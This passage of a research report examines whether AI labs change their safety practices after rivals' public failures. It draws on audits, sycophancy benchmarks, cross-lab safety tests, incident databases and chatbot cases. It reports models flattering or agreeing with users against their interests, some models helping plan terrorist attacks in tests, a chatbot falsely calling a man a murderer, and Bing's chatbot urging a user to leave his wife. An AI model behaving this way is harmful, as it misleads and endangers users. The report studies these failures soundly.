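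Telling people that the systems were different limited the spread of blame much more than a name did. In an experiment with 403 participants, Longoni and colleagues told some of them that states hired different contractors and that the resulting algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the rating for the other algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, which was not significantly different from the rating for a person. However, the statement was strongly worded and came from the researchers. A lab that said the same about its own model during a rival's scandal would have an obvious motive, and its claim would be less plausible because labs train their models in broadly similar ways.

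Human oversight also removed the effect. People who learned that the other algorithm would only assist a human decision-maker rated a mistake as less likely (4.30) than people judging an algorithm that decided alone (5.39).

These results suggest that a lab can avoid some of the blame by persuading people that its model is different or that humans check the model's work. It could make either claim without making the model any safer, so even if blame spreads, a rival lab may respond with advertising rather than safety changes.

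Companies have a harder time distancing themselves from another company's failure when they use the same system. Longoni and colleagues describe how Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, whose algorithm wrongly stopped many customers from returning products. The resulting class action also named other companies that had automated their refund policies.

Labs could instead join a common safety standard, which none of these experiments tested. A shared standard makes its members look more alike, so it could make blame spread more easily between them. But Responsible Care, the chemical industry's shared safety program, seems to have protected that industry's reputation.

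### Share prices after AI failures

Share prices can show whether investors expect a failure to cost the rivals money. The usual method is an event study, which compares what a share did around the event with what it would normally have done:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β come from the share's earlier trading, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If the market rises 1 percent, a share with an α of zero and a β of 1 should rise 1 percent, so a fall of 2 percent is an abnormal return of −3 percent. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a few days.

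*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) compared stock returns at the firms at fault with those of the rest of their industry. Five American banks and financial companies that had AI incidents lost an average of 21.04 percent in short-term cumulative abnormal returns, while the financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days. With only five firms, one bad case could account for much of the 21 percent, and banks mostly use AI rather than develop it. Even so, the industry's loss was less than a hundredth of the loss at the firms responsible, whereas in the experiments people's opinion of AIs in general moved 39 to 63 percent as much as their opinion of the AI at fault. The industry's loss was also less than half of the 0.3 percent that the average chemical accident before Bhopal cost other firms.

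A loss of 0.13 percent can still add up across an industry. If the failed firm were worth $10 billion and the industry $5 trillion, the firm would lose about $2.1 billion and the industry $6.5 billion. But each competitor would lose so little that it would have hardly any reason to spend money preventing the next incident.

Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and also found that they lowered the firm's value (*Are companies better off with AI?*). The losses were larger for small firms and for recent failures. Inaccurate systems reduced share prices most, followed by safety failures, privacy failures and unfair treatment. These findings are about the firms that failed, so they don't measure spillover to other firms.

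In the best-known case involving an AI lab, the rival seems to have gained. In February 2023, a promotional video showed Google's new chatbot Bard making a factual error about which satellite first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9 percent during the day while Microsoft's rose 3 percent, according to TechRadar's *Google's ChatGPT rival Bard is already off to a terrible start* (2023). CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) reported that Alphabet closed down more than 7 percent. These are raw price changes for one day, and a report carried by Dawn also blamed a disappointing company event and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had shown off its own AI search engine the day before. Investors may have been betting on which company would win in AI search, and treated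 the error as one more piece of evidence.

No event study seems to isolate AI labs and compare the one at fault with its competitors, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the period these studies cover and had no daily share price. Researchers could still have measured how a scandal at OpenAI affected Alphabet or Meta, but those companies make most of their money from advertising, so a chatbot scandal elsewhere would barely affect their share prices. Ownership also makes the results harder to interpret. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google in Anthropic, so a failure at one lab can lower a competitor's share price simply because the competitor owns part of that lab.

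Recent financial research has looked at related questions:

- *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses an event study, but of model releases by labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.
- *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) measures returns from the day before to the day after several pieces of news about Anthropic. Around the news of February 24, 2026, the sharpest falls were at companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened. This shows that news about a private lab can move other firms' shares within three days, but the news was about what AI could do, not about a failure.
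- *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) draws on 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and finds that investors price some kinds of AI risk differently from others. It studies risks that many firms share, so it can't separate a culprit from its rivals.

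## Repeated tests of firms that were publicly named and firms that were not

To find out whether a company responded to a rival's failure, someone has to test its product before and after the failure. Surveys and share prices can show only that the company had a reason to respond. The closest anyone has come is a pair of audits of face-analysis software. Researchers tested three companies' products in 2017, named the companies publicly, and retested the products in 2018 along with those of two competitors they had not named. Tests of chatbots cover more companies and more serious behavior, but researchers have rarely repeated them.

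### Gender Shades and the retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It covered the versions that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, offered in April and May 2017. Existing sets of test photographs contained few darker-skinned women (4.4 percent in one of them), so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from pictures of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the new set.

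All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Differences in picture quality between countries did not fully explain the gap. On the South African pictures, which were the most consistent, Microsoft's software made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using the same photographs, which they had not shared with any company. They added Amazon, which was promoting its face recognition to police, and Kairos, a small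 company that had responded publicly to Gender Shades.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

When IBM repeated the test itself, it measured an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, much lower than the rate Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer for a face the software detected.

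### What the comparison supports

The named companies clearly improved. For Microsoft and IBM, the evidence that Gender Shades influenced them is stronger than timing alone, because both referred to it when they announced their new versions. Face++ gave much less explanation, at least in English.

Six months after the press coverage, Amazon and Kairos, two competitors that had not been named, were making about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the named companies had made in 2017. Both could have checked their own products, because the paper described the test well enough for IBM to copy it. Kairos's founder had even published an article about the problem, which he said mattered to him personally as a minority founder in the industry.

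The main weakness of this comparison is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. But to match IBM's improvement of 17.7 percentage points, the smallest of the three, Kairos would have had to start at an error rate of about 40 percent and Amazon at about 49 percent, which is close to random guessing. A large improvement at Amazon is therefore hard to believe. One at Kairos is possible, but would mean that it started out worse than any company in the first audit.

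Five companies is also a very small sample. There are ten ways to choose three companies out of five, so if naming made no difference and the researchers had picked names at random, the three named companies would still have come out best one time in ten. But the researchers chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their large market shares, and Face++ to see whether software from an Asian company had different weaknesses. Companies like these might have fixed the fault sooner than Kairos without any publicity. Amazon had already had bad publicity too, because the American Civil Liberties Union had tested its face-matching service and criticized it.

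### Amazon after it was named

*Actionable Auditing* publicly named Amazon in early 2019, which gives a rough second experiment. Buolamwini had already written to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking the company to stop supplying police. Amazon did not reply directly, and a retest a couple of months later found no improvement, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. After the results came out, Amazon objected that the audit had tested face analysis, a separate service from face recognition, and had used an old version. It said its own test of a newer version on 12,000 images found no significant difference in accuracy, Biometric Update reported.

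*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon and Microsoft again in October 2019, along with Clarifai, which earlier audits had not covered. It used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities and compared accuracy for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. Celebrity photographs may be easier than pictures of parliamentarians, so Amazon's improvement may be smaller than it looks. But the photographs were hard enough to reveal a large gap at Clarifai.

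Amazon seems to have fixed its software around the time it was named, while Clarifai, which nobody had named, still had the problem more than a year and a half after Gender Shades. However, Amazon released its new version in November 2018, after Buolamwini's letter but before *Actionable Auditing* came out. If that version contained the fix, private warnings, criticism of the face-matching service or ordinary development must have played a part.

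Raji and colleagues also used the celebrity photographs to compare each company's results on two tasks. The earlier audits had covered only gender, but the new one also tested whether the software could estimate age to within about four years. On age, the gap between the best and worst groups was 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon, but only 11.2 at Clarifai. Microsoft and Amazon had nearly eliminated the gap on gender, the task that had been publicized, but still had a very large one on age. Age is harder to estimate, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with publicity.

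Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, ran the celebrity photographs again and found that the repair had lasted, with gender accuracy changing by less than one point at either company. Age accuracy, however, had fallen by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft. They suspected that fixing one task might have damaged another, but could not check without access to the software.

The improvements were also less general than the early retests suggested. On a set of high-resolution portraits, Face++ was 21 points less accurate for Black women than for the groups it handled best, although its largest gap on the parliamentary photographs had been only 3.6 points in 2018. Microsoft's gap was about 1 point on the portraits but 20 points on a more varied set of photos from Flickr, where it was least accurate for Black men.

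### What became of the products

Larger changes came later, and mostly for other reasons. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market and Amazon suspended police use of its service for a year. Microsoft said it would wait for federal regulation before selling the technology to police, according to a Reuters report on Gadgets 360 (2021). Because all three companies were responding to the protests, their nearly simultaneous decisions are poor evidence that they learned from each other's faults. Common Dreams (2021) reported that Amazon extended its suspension "until further notice" in May 2021 without giving a reason.

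In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that claimed to infer gender, age and emotional state. This went further than repairing them, since a gender guess can harm people even when it is accurate on average. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives* (Ferreira and Valença, 2026) reviewed three products and found that Amazon and Face++ still offered gender recognition, while Google had removed gender labels from its image service. Gender Shades had not tested Google because Google had no public gender classifier in 2017. Eight years after the audit, the industry still had no common rule on whether to sell gender recognition.

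### Sycophancy tests after the GPT-4o episode

A natural subject for such tests of chatbots is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users, because it was too sycophantic (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025).

Rival labs' models had the same flaw. The ELEPHANT test, published in 2025, measures how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models scored an average of 45 percentage points above humans. When the test presented a moral conflict, the models approved of whichever side the user took in 48 percent of cases. One likely cause is that labs across the industry train models on human ratings of their answers. An analysis of Anthropic's rating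 data found that agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of a high rating.

If OpenAI's embarrassment had made the whole industry more careful, models released afterward should be less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gives the broadest view, plotting 102 models from 17 companies by release date. Its main measure was whether a model offered more considerations for or against what a person was already inclined to do. Every model offered more in favor. Sycophancy did not trend upward over time, and the two other measures, flattery and agreement, showed no significant trend in either direction. This is some evidence against a large industry-wide improvement. However, a trend line through 17 companies could hide progress at two or three of them, and the analysis was not designed to detect a change in April 2025.

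In the same research, almost three quarters of the 102 models were less sycophantic than the average of the two OpenAI models in the main experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. That average can't show whether OpenAI had improved, because it combines a model released before the scandal, GPT-4o, with one released after it, GPT-5.2.

OpenAI did better in a more recent test. *FIGS* (2026) scored eight models on 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy and 110 that check for the opposite fault, coldness toward someone who needs sympathy. Two of the models were from OpenAI, one each from Google, Anthropic and xAI, and three from Chinese labs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy conversations, compared with 64.4 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

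The eight models then repeated the conversations with an added instruction to put accuracy first. Each model's failure rate fell by at least 24.3 points, so every model must have started at 24.3 percent or higher. GPT-6 Astra was therefore either the best of the eight or within about 3 points of the best. This fits the idea that OpenAI worked hardest on the problem because its failure was publicized. But nobody had tested OpenAI's and its rivals' models on these conversations before April 2025, so it's also possible that OpenAI just had the most capable model.

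Sycophancy was already falling before the GPT-4o scandal. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and Davinci. The newer models agreed with users much less often and took neutral positions more often. Three companies had therefore reduced sycophancy without a major scandal about it. Researchers who tested the same companies only in early 2024 and late 2025 could easily have credited all the improvement to the GPT-4o episode.

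Model size is another complication. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a test in which users press the model over several messages. Within a family of models, larger ones had sycophancy rates up to 81.4 percent lower, and versions trained to reason had rates up to 21.6 percent lower. A lab that replaces a small model with a larger one may therefore improve its score without working on sycophancy.

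### Suicidal users and planned violence

Tests of more dangerous behavior have the same gaps. After families sued OpenAI over teenagers' deaths, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) put five questions to an older and a newer model from each of four companies in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 and 3 from Google, Grok 3 and 4 from xAI, and R1 and V3.2 from the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

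One question was what protocol the model follows if a user expresses thoughts of self-harm or severe distress. The others concerned the responsibilities of AI systems toward users, abusive messages, training on personal data, and sharing or selling that data. Aaronson and Moreno compared the answers without giving the models numerical scores.

On self-harm, GPT-4o described a five-step protocol that included expressing concern and offering crisis resources. GPT-5 added a suggestion to call emergency services if the user was in imminent danger. Both Gemini models offered crisis resources and refused to provide harmful content. Grok 4 described a more definite procedure than Grok 3 did and said it followed this procedure "every single time," but only once it judged that the risk was "genuine and imminent." DeepSeek's answers became less specific, going from a seven-step protocol in R1 to general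 statements about how systems ought to behave in V3.2.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that developers respond to user concerns and change how they train their models. The answers on self-harm only weakly support this. OpenAI, the company under the most pressure, did not obviously change more than xAI. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, before the best-known lawsuit against OpenAI in late August, so their original training can't have been a response to it. The versions available in December may have included later updates, since labs do update models after release. Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 came out after the lawsuit, and DeepSeek's answer had become less specific.

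Asking a chatbot about its protocol also doesn't test what it does when someone is in danger. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that chatbots' descriptions of their own systems are unreliable. For example, OpenAI's and xAI's chatbots gave assurances about personal data that conflicted with press reports.

Another problem is that a newer model can give informed answers about a rival's scandal even if its own company changed nothing because of it. One of DeepSeek V3.2's answers included references to tragic incidents and a California law on companion chatbots, and another included a description of a data leak at DeepSeek itself. These details may simply have come from news coverage in the model's training data or from a web search.

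OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the early summer of 2025, which allows a comparison of how willing the models were to help with planned violence. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the testing used simulated conversations in which an AI system played the user, and the companies had relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's tests covered other subjects, such as factual errors and resistance to users who try to override a model's rules.

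Anthropic also tested for sycophancy, only a couple of months after OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-4o update. Every model except o3 showed some. OpenAI made both o3 and some of the models that did badly, so whether it seemed to have improved more than Anthropic would depend on which models someone compared. There was also no earlier round of the same tests, so the results can't show whether either company had improved.

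### A design that could separate influence from general progress

Most cross-lab tests measure models at only one point in time, for practical reasons. Researchers write new tests in response to scandals, and by then the company has often withdrawn the faulty version. The multi-turn sycophancy test, for example, appeared in May 2025 and cited OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update as a reason for the work. Labs also retire old models, so researchers can't collect the missing baseline later. Good tests can also become unavailable. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer provides the parliamentary photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The group decided to release the companies' original results instead.

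A better study would begin before anyone knew which company would have the next scandal. Researchers would write private sets of prompts on several unrelated behaviors, such as sycophancy, answers to suicidal users and help with violence. They would send them to every major lab's models each month and save the answers. When one lab had a scandal over one behavior, they could compare its rivals' progress on that behavior with the same rivals' progress on the others:

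estimated influence on rivals = fall in failures on the publicized behavior − fall in failures on the other behaviors

Here is how that might look for a sycophancy scandal, with invented numbers:

| | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab at fault, sycophancy | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Rival labs, sycophancy | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Rival labs, other behaviors | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

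Rivals improved by 15 points on sycophancy and by 8 points on everything else, so the scandal accounts for at most 7 points of their improvement on sycophancy. The lab at fault improved by 30 points, 15 more than its rivals, but that difference measures how much more a company does when the scandal is its own. If the rivals had learned enough from the scandal to improve by 30 points too, the difference would be zero, even though the scandal would have had a larger effect on them.

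The estimate of the scandal's influence depends heavily on which other behaviors researchers use for comparison. In *FIGS*, the instruction that reduced sycophancy made all eight models colder, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures on the coldness conversations rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent. If researchers used coldness as the comparison, they would overestimate the scandal's influence, because a lab that reduced sycophancy would also get worse on coldness. If they used a behavior too similar to sycophancy, one repair could improve both and hide the influence.

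They would also need several months of results from before the scandal to check that the behaviors had been improving at similar rates. One earlier measurement is not enough. In the face audits, Microsoft's accuracy on age fell by 21 points in about two years, and nobody outside the company knew why.

Testing each model through both its consumer app and its developer interface would help show how a rival lab had changed it. *FIGS* cut Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64.4 to 7.4 percent with a single added instruction, and a lab could make a similar change to its app in an afternoon. If only the app improved, the rival had probably added a patch, whereas improvement in both would make it more likely that the rival had retrained the model.

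Even this design could not rule out that rivals improved because of a new law aimed at the same behavior, or because of a fix they had begun before the scandal and happened to release after it. Researchers would have to follow several scandals over different behaviors and see whether rivals repeatedly improved soon after the publicity. They would also have to keep the prompts private throughout, or labs could train their models to pass.

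## What incident databases record about company responses

Researchers can't run those tests on past failures, so they depend on records. Three public databases hold thousands of them: the AI Incident Database; AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies); and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. Two research teams have used these databases to study what happens after a failure. They learned something about how the companies at fault respond, but very little about how competitors do.

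### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database began as an attempt to help companies learn from each other. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argued that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no shared record of them. The database was based mainly on aviation's public archive of accident investigations. It also drew on a numbered list of known software security flaws, which lets people at different companies be sure they are discussing the same flaw.

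McGregor imagined a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. An employee searches the database for "translate" and finds a case in which "good morning" was translated as "attack them", which led to a user's arrest. The company can't prevent every such error, but it can label the text as machine-translated. Adding the label would be a good example of vicarious learning, but the database wouldn't record it, because it covers failures and not what readers do about them.

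Anyone can submit a news article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. Editors review submissions and group articles about the same event into one numbered incident. Near misses can also count as incidents. AIAAIC also accepts public submissions and compiles its entries by hand. It covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD monitor is mostly automated. Its software collects news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and unrelated stories.

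The OECD monitor is much larger than the AI Incident Database because it is automated. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, compared with 1,460 incidents in the database. But the monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news months later can become a new entry. The number of entries therefore partly reflects the amount of news coverage.

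All three databases depend on public information, usually news articles. From a news article, an editor usually can't tell why a model failed or what its developer did to fix it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers have much fuller data on their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) also cautions that collecting incidents doesn't by itself produce learning.

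### How rarely companies respond officially

In 2023 the AI Incident Database's editors tagged articles that contained a response from the company responsible. They looked for public, official statements that at least acknowledged the incident directly and ideally explained what had gone wrong and what the company was doing to prevent a repeat. Richards and colleagues examined a copy of the database from March 10, 2025, which held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 48 incidents, or 5 percent, had a tagged response.

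Richards and colleagues give two totals for the tagged reports, 64 in one sentence and 163 elsewhere. The larger figure must be right, because it matches their statement that editors had tagged 3.4 percent of all reports.

Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses that a company volunteered. Some others were comments that journalists or regulators requested, and these often blamed someone else. For example, when a hospital found that a system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the developer said that customers could adjust the system themselves. Many of the tagged reports weren't from companies. After fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, the editors tagged 21 reports of what parents, the police, politicians and others had done.

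The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, Google's statement about inaccurate historical images from Gemini, and a robot company's report on a security robot that had collided with a toddler. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn and improve without saying what they had learned or would do differently. No company seemed to have submitted its own response to the database. The responses contained almost nothing a competitor could use to avoid the same mistake.

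Richards and colleagues found no sign that responses were more common when it was clear which company to ask. The same organization had both developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in 33 percent of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had developed or deployed the system were 9 percent of the total but 29 percent of those with a response.

These figures reflect less badly on companies than they seem to, because most of the anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, and the tagged responses came from victims and others who wanted something done. If we exclude the anonymous incidents from both counts, cases with a single responsible organization make up about 50 percent of the incidents and 47 percent of those with a response. With only 34 responses left, that gap is too small to mean much. Being identifiable doesn't seem to have made companies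 respond more, but there is little evidence that it made them respond less.

Company responses may have depended more on who was harmed. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents in which a company responded after its own system harmed its users. In three of them, authorities had held the company to account, in some cases under existing trade or data law. Most of the other responses were slight, such as a brief acknowledgment or a temporarily disabled feature. But when Microsoft harmed another organization, it opened an inquiry within a month. Richards and colleagues found no response from the model's developer when something went wrong with products that other businesses had built on a large technology company's language model. There are very few cases, but they fit the idea that companies respond to whoever can impose consequences on them.

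### What the press reports after a failure

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, counted a much wider range of responses, including actions by courts, regulators and other outsiders. They used 9,705 entries from the three databases, 7,027 of them from the OECD monitor. For each entry they used one article, normally the first that the database linked to it. They didn't remove duplicates between databases, so a famous failure could be counted three times.

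A language model, GPT-5-mini, did the labeling in two steps. It first read each article and listed the actions taken after the incident. From an article on disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app, for example, it extracted nine statements, including that YouTube had apologized and removed more than 50 channels. It found no response in 2,803 entries, and a formatting problem eliminated nine more, which left 6,893. The model then used each entry's list to assign it up to five of 32 labels.

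Twenty-three of the labels came from an MIT classification of ways to reduce AI risk, which its creators had drawn from published frameworks. Real responses included things that those frameworks didn't treat separately, such as lawsuits and denials, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine labels. Seven of these make up four new categories:

| New category | Examples | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
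| Restriction | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a product, suspending a service in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Legal action | Lawsuits, prosecutions, regulators' investigations, fines | 33.5–44.6% |
| Financial remedies and market limits | Compensation, settlements, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act, concealing a known harm | 3.3–4.4% |

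The ranges show the lowest and highest shares among the three databases, and one entry can belong to several categories. Of the other two new labels, one covers investigations of an incident and the other covers training or support for people. Investigation was the most common label overall, appearing in 30 to 43 percent of entries. Together, the nine new labels made up 36.9 percent of all labels in the AI Incident Database, 37.1 percent in AIAAIC and 41.9 percent in the OECD monitor.

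To check the model's labels, two people independently labeled 300 entries. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels two labelers share divided by the number of different labels they used between them. If one chooses "investigation" and "lawsuit" and the other chooses "investigation" and "compensation," they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one of them and 0.81 with the other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 between the two people and 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each person.

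So the model's labels agreed with each person's labels more than the people's labels agreed with each other. But neither the people nor the model received definitions of the labels. The people also saw only the model's lists of actions, not the articles, so these scores can't show whether the lists were accurate. To check accuracy, the team had another language model compare 375 extracted statements with the original articles, and it rated 86.7 percent of the statements faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the name of whoever made a claim.

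A bigger limitation is that these are only reported responses. A company that promises a fix can get the same label as one that delivers it, and Popchanovska and colleagues didn't check whether any response was carried out or reduced harm. Relying on the press also distorts the shares, because reporters cover lawsuits and fines but usually don't cover a company that quietly retrains its model or changes its internal testing. They also rarely write about a company's failure to respond, so companies probably avoid responsibility more often than the table suggests.

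### Two chatbot cases

Popchanovska and colleagues traced the reported responses in five groups of cases, including one with Air Canada. The airline's website chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after traveling. The advice contradicted the airline's policy, but he relied on it and paid full fare. Air Canada said it would update the chatbot but refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, and Air Canada said it would comply.

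The record includes Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot, but not whether the airline did so. Every other company with a customer service chatbot also had reason to check what promises its chatbot was generating, but the record doesn't show whether any of them did.

In another case, ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. A digital rights group, noyb, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. One reported change was that ChatGPT now searched current news articles for information. GPT-5-mini also labeled the entry as a restriction, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of its own AI news summaries in the UK. A researcher who relied on the labels would think OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT, while one who noticed Apple's name might think Apple had reacted to OpenAI's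 failure, although the suspension concerned a different system.

### Why the databases can't show learning between companies

Each entry starts from one failure and the company behind it. The tag that Richards and colleagues studied was defined as covering responses from whoever was allegedly responsible. Popchanovska and colleagues' method could record a competitor's change if the article mentioned one, and occasionally did. One entry includes several technology companies' 2020 announcements that they would stop selling face recognition to police. But none of the 32 labels identifies an action as a competitor's. The first article linked to a failure will also often predate any change that a competitor makes because of it.

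The AI Incident Database connects some failures at different companies. Its editors can mark a new event as a variant of an earlier one with similar causes and harms, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). A variant at a second company would suggest that it hadn't learned from the first company's failure. The absence of a variant would be much weaker evidence that it had learned, because the second company may never have had the fault, or reporters may not have noticed it.

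Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, came closest to a test across companies. They combined the three databases, removed duplicates and compared the incidents with the risks that 328 companies described in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Unlike most changes in safety practice, these filings are public and dated. Companies began to warn investors about a type of AI risk on 972 occasions. Only 6 percent of these followed an incident of that type at the company itself within the previous 12 months, while 98 percent followed one at another company.

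This is weaker evidence that companies learn from each other than it looks, because incidents are so common that almost any date comes soon after one at another company. Ninety-four percent of the new warnings came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and Allmendinger and colleagues think companies were reacting to the same change in technology at about the same time. The filings also leave out private labs such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the analysis except Google's parent, Alphabet. Finally, a company can warn its investors about a risk without doing anything to reduce it.

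### What a useful record would contain

A database that could show learning would need entries for competitors as well as for the company at fault. Here is what one might contain, with invented labs and dates:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The failure and when the press reported it | Lab A's chatbot recommends a dangerous drug combination; March 3 |
| Whether the competitor had the same fault | Lab B's chatbot does so in 6 of 20 tests on March 5 |
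| What the competitor changed | Lab B adds a filter to its app but leaves the model alone |
| When work began and when users got the change | January 12; April 2 |
| The stated reason, with its source and date | An internal memo of March 6 cites Lab A and moves the release up from June |
| Other possible causes | A law on medical chatbots takes effect on July 1 |
| Whether the change worked | Lab B's chatbot fails 1 of 20 tests on April 10 |

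In this example, Lab B was already building the filter, and Lab A's failure brought it forward by about two months. An outsider would need both the start date and the memo to work that out.

To show how one lab's failure affects other labs, an incident database would need to record the competitors that checked their chatbots and changed nothing, and those that never checked, as well as those that made changes. If editors recorded only the competitors that acted, publicized failures would appear to improve safety practices more often than they do.

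Public sources can partly document how companies respond to incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) compiles 487 records of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents, which are systems that can act through software tools. The registry has a field for remediation, and each record includes a supporting quotation from a source. Editors could require the same evidence when recording a competitor's stated reason for changing its safety practices. But Kumar and colleagues found too little information on how safeguards had performed to analyze it, even for the systems directly involved.

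Start dates, internal reasons and decisions to do nothing would mostly have to come from the labs. The reporting laws in the European Union and California could be a starting point, although they require a company to report only its own serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the EU's AI Act, depending on the harm, and usually 15 days in California. An authority that received such a report could ask the other labs whether they had looked for the same fault, what they found and what they changed.

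## Five chatbot failures and whether rivals changed anything

Incident databases mostly leave out competitors, but for a few famous failures, company announcements, reporters' tests and regulators' files provide some of the missing information. The four questions about Tay also apply to five cases from 2023 to 2026. The questions are how fast the firm acted, whether rivals had the same flaw, whether those rivals changed before they were embarrassed themselves, and whether a written norm or law followed.

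### Bing's chatbot "Sydney"

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers on February 7, 2023. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours and got bizarre answers, including that its real name was Sydney, according to AI Business' *Microsoft Curbs Bing AI Chatbot After Weird Behavior*. The chatbot also told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

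Roose's column came out on February 16. The next day Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. It explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. The chatbot also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

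The limit was stricter than the fault seemed to require. TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the first seven days* reported that Microsoft had traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Within weeks, Microsoft had raised the limits to 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

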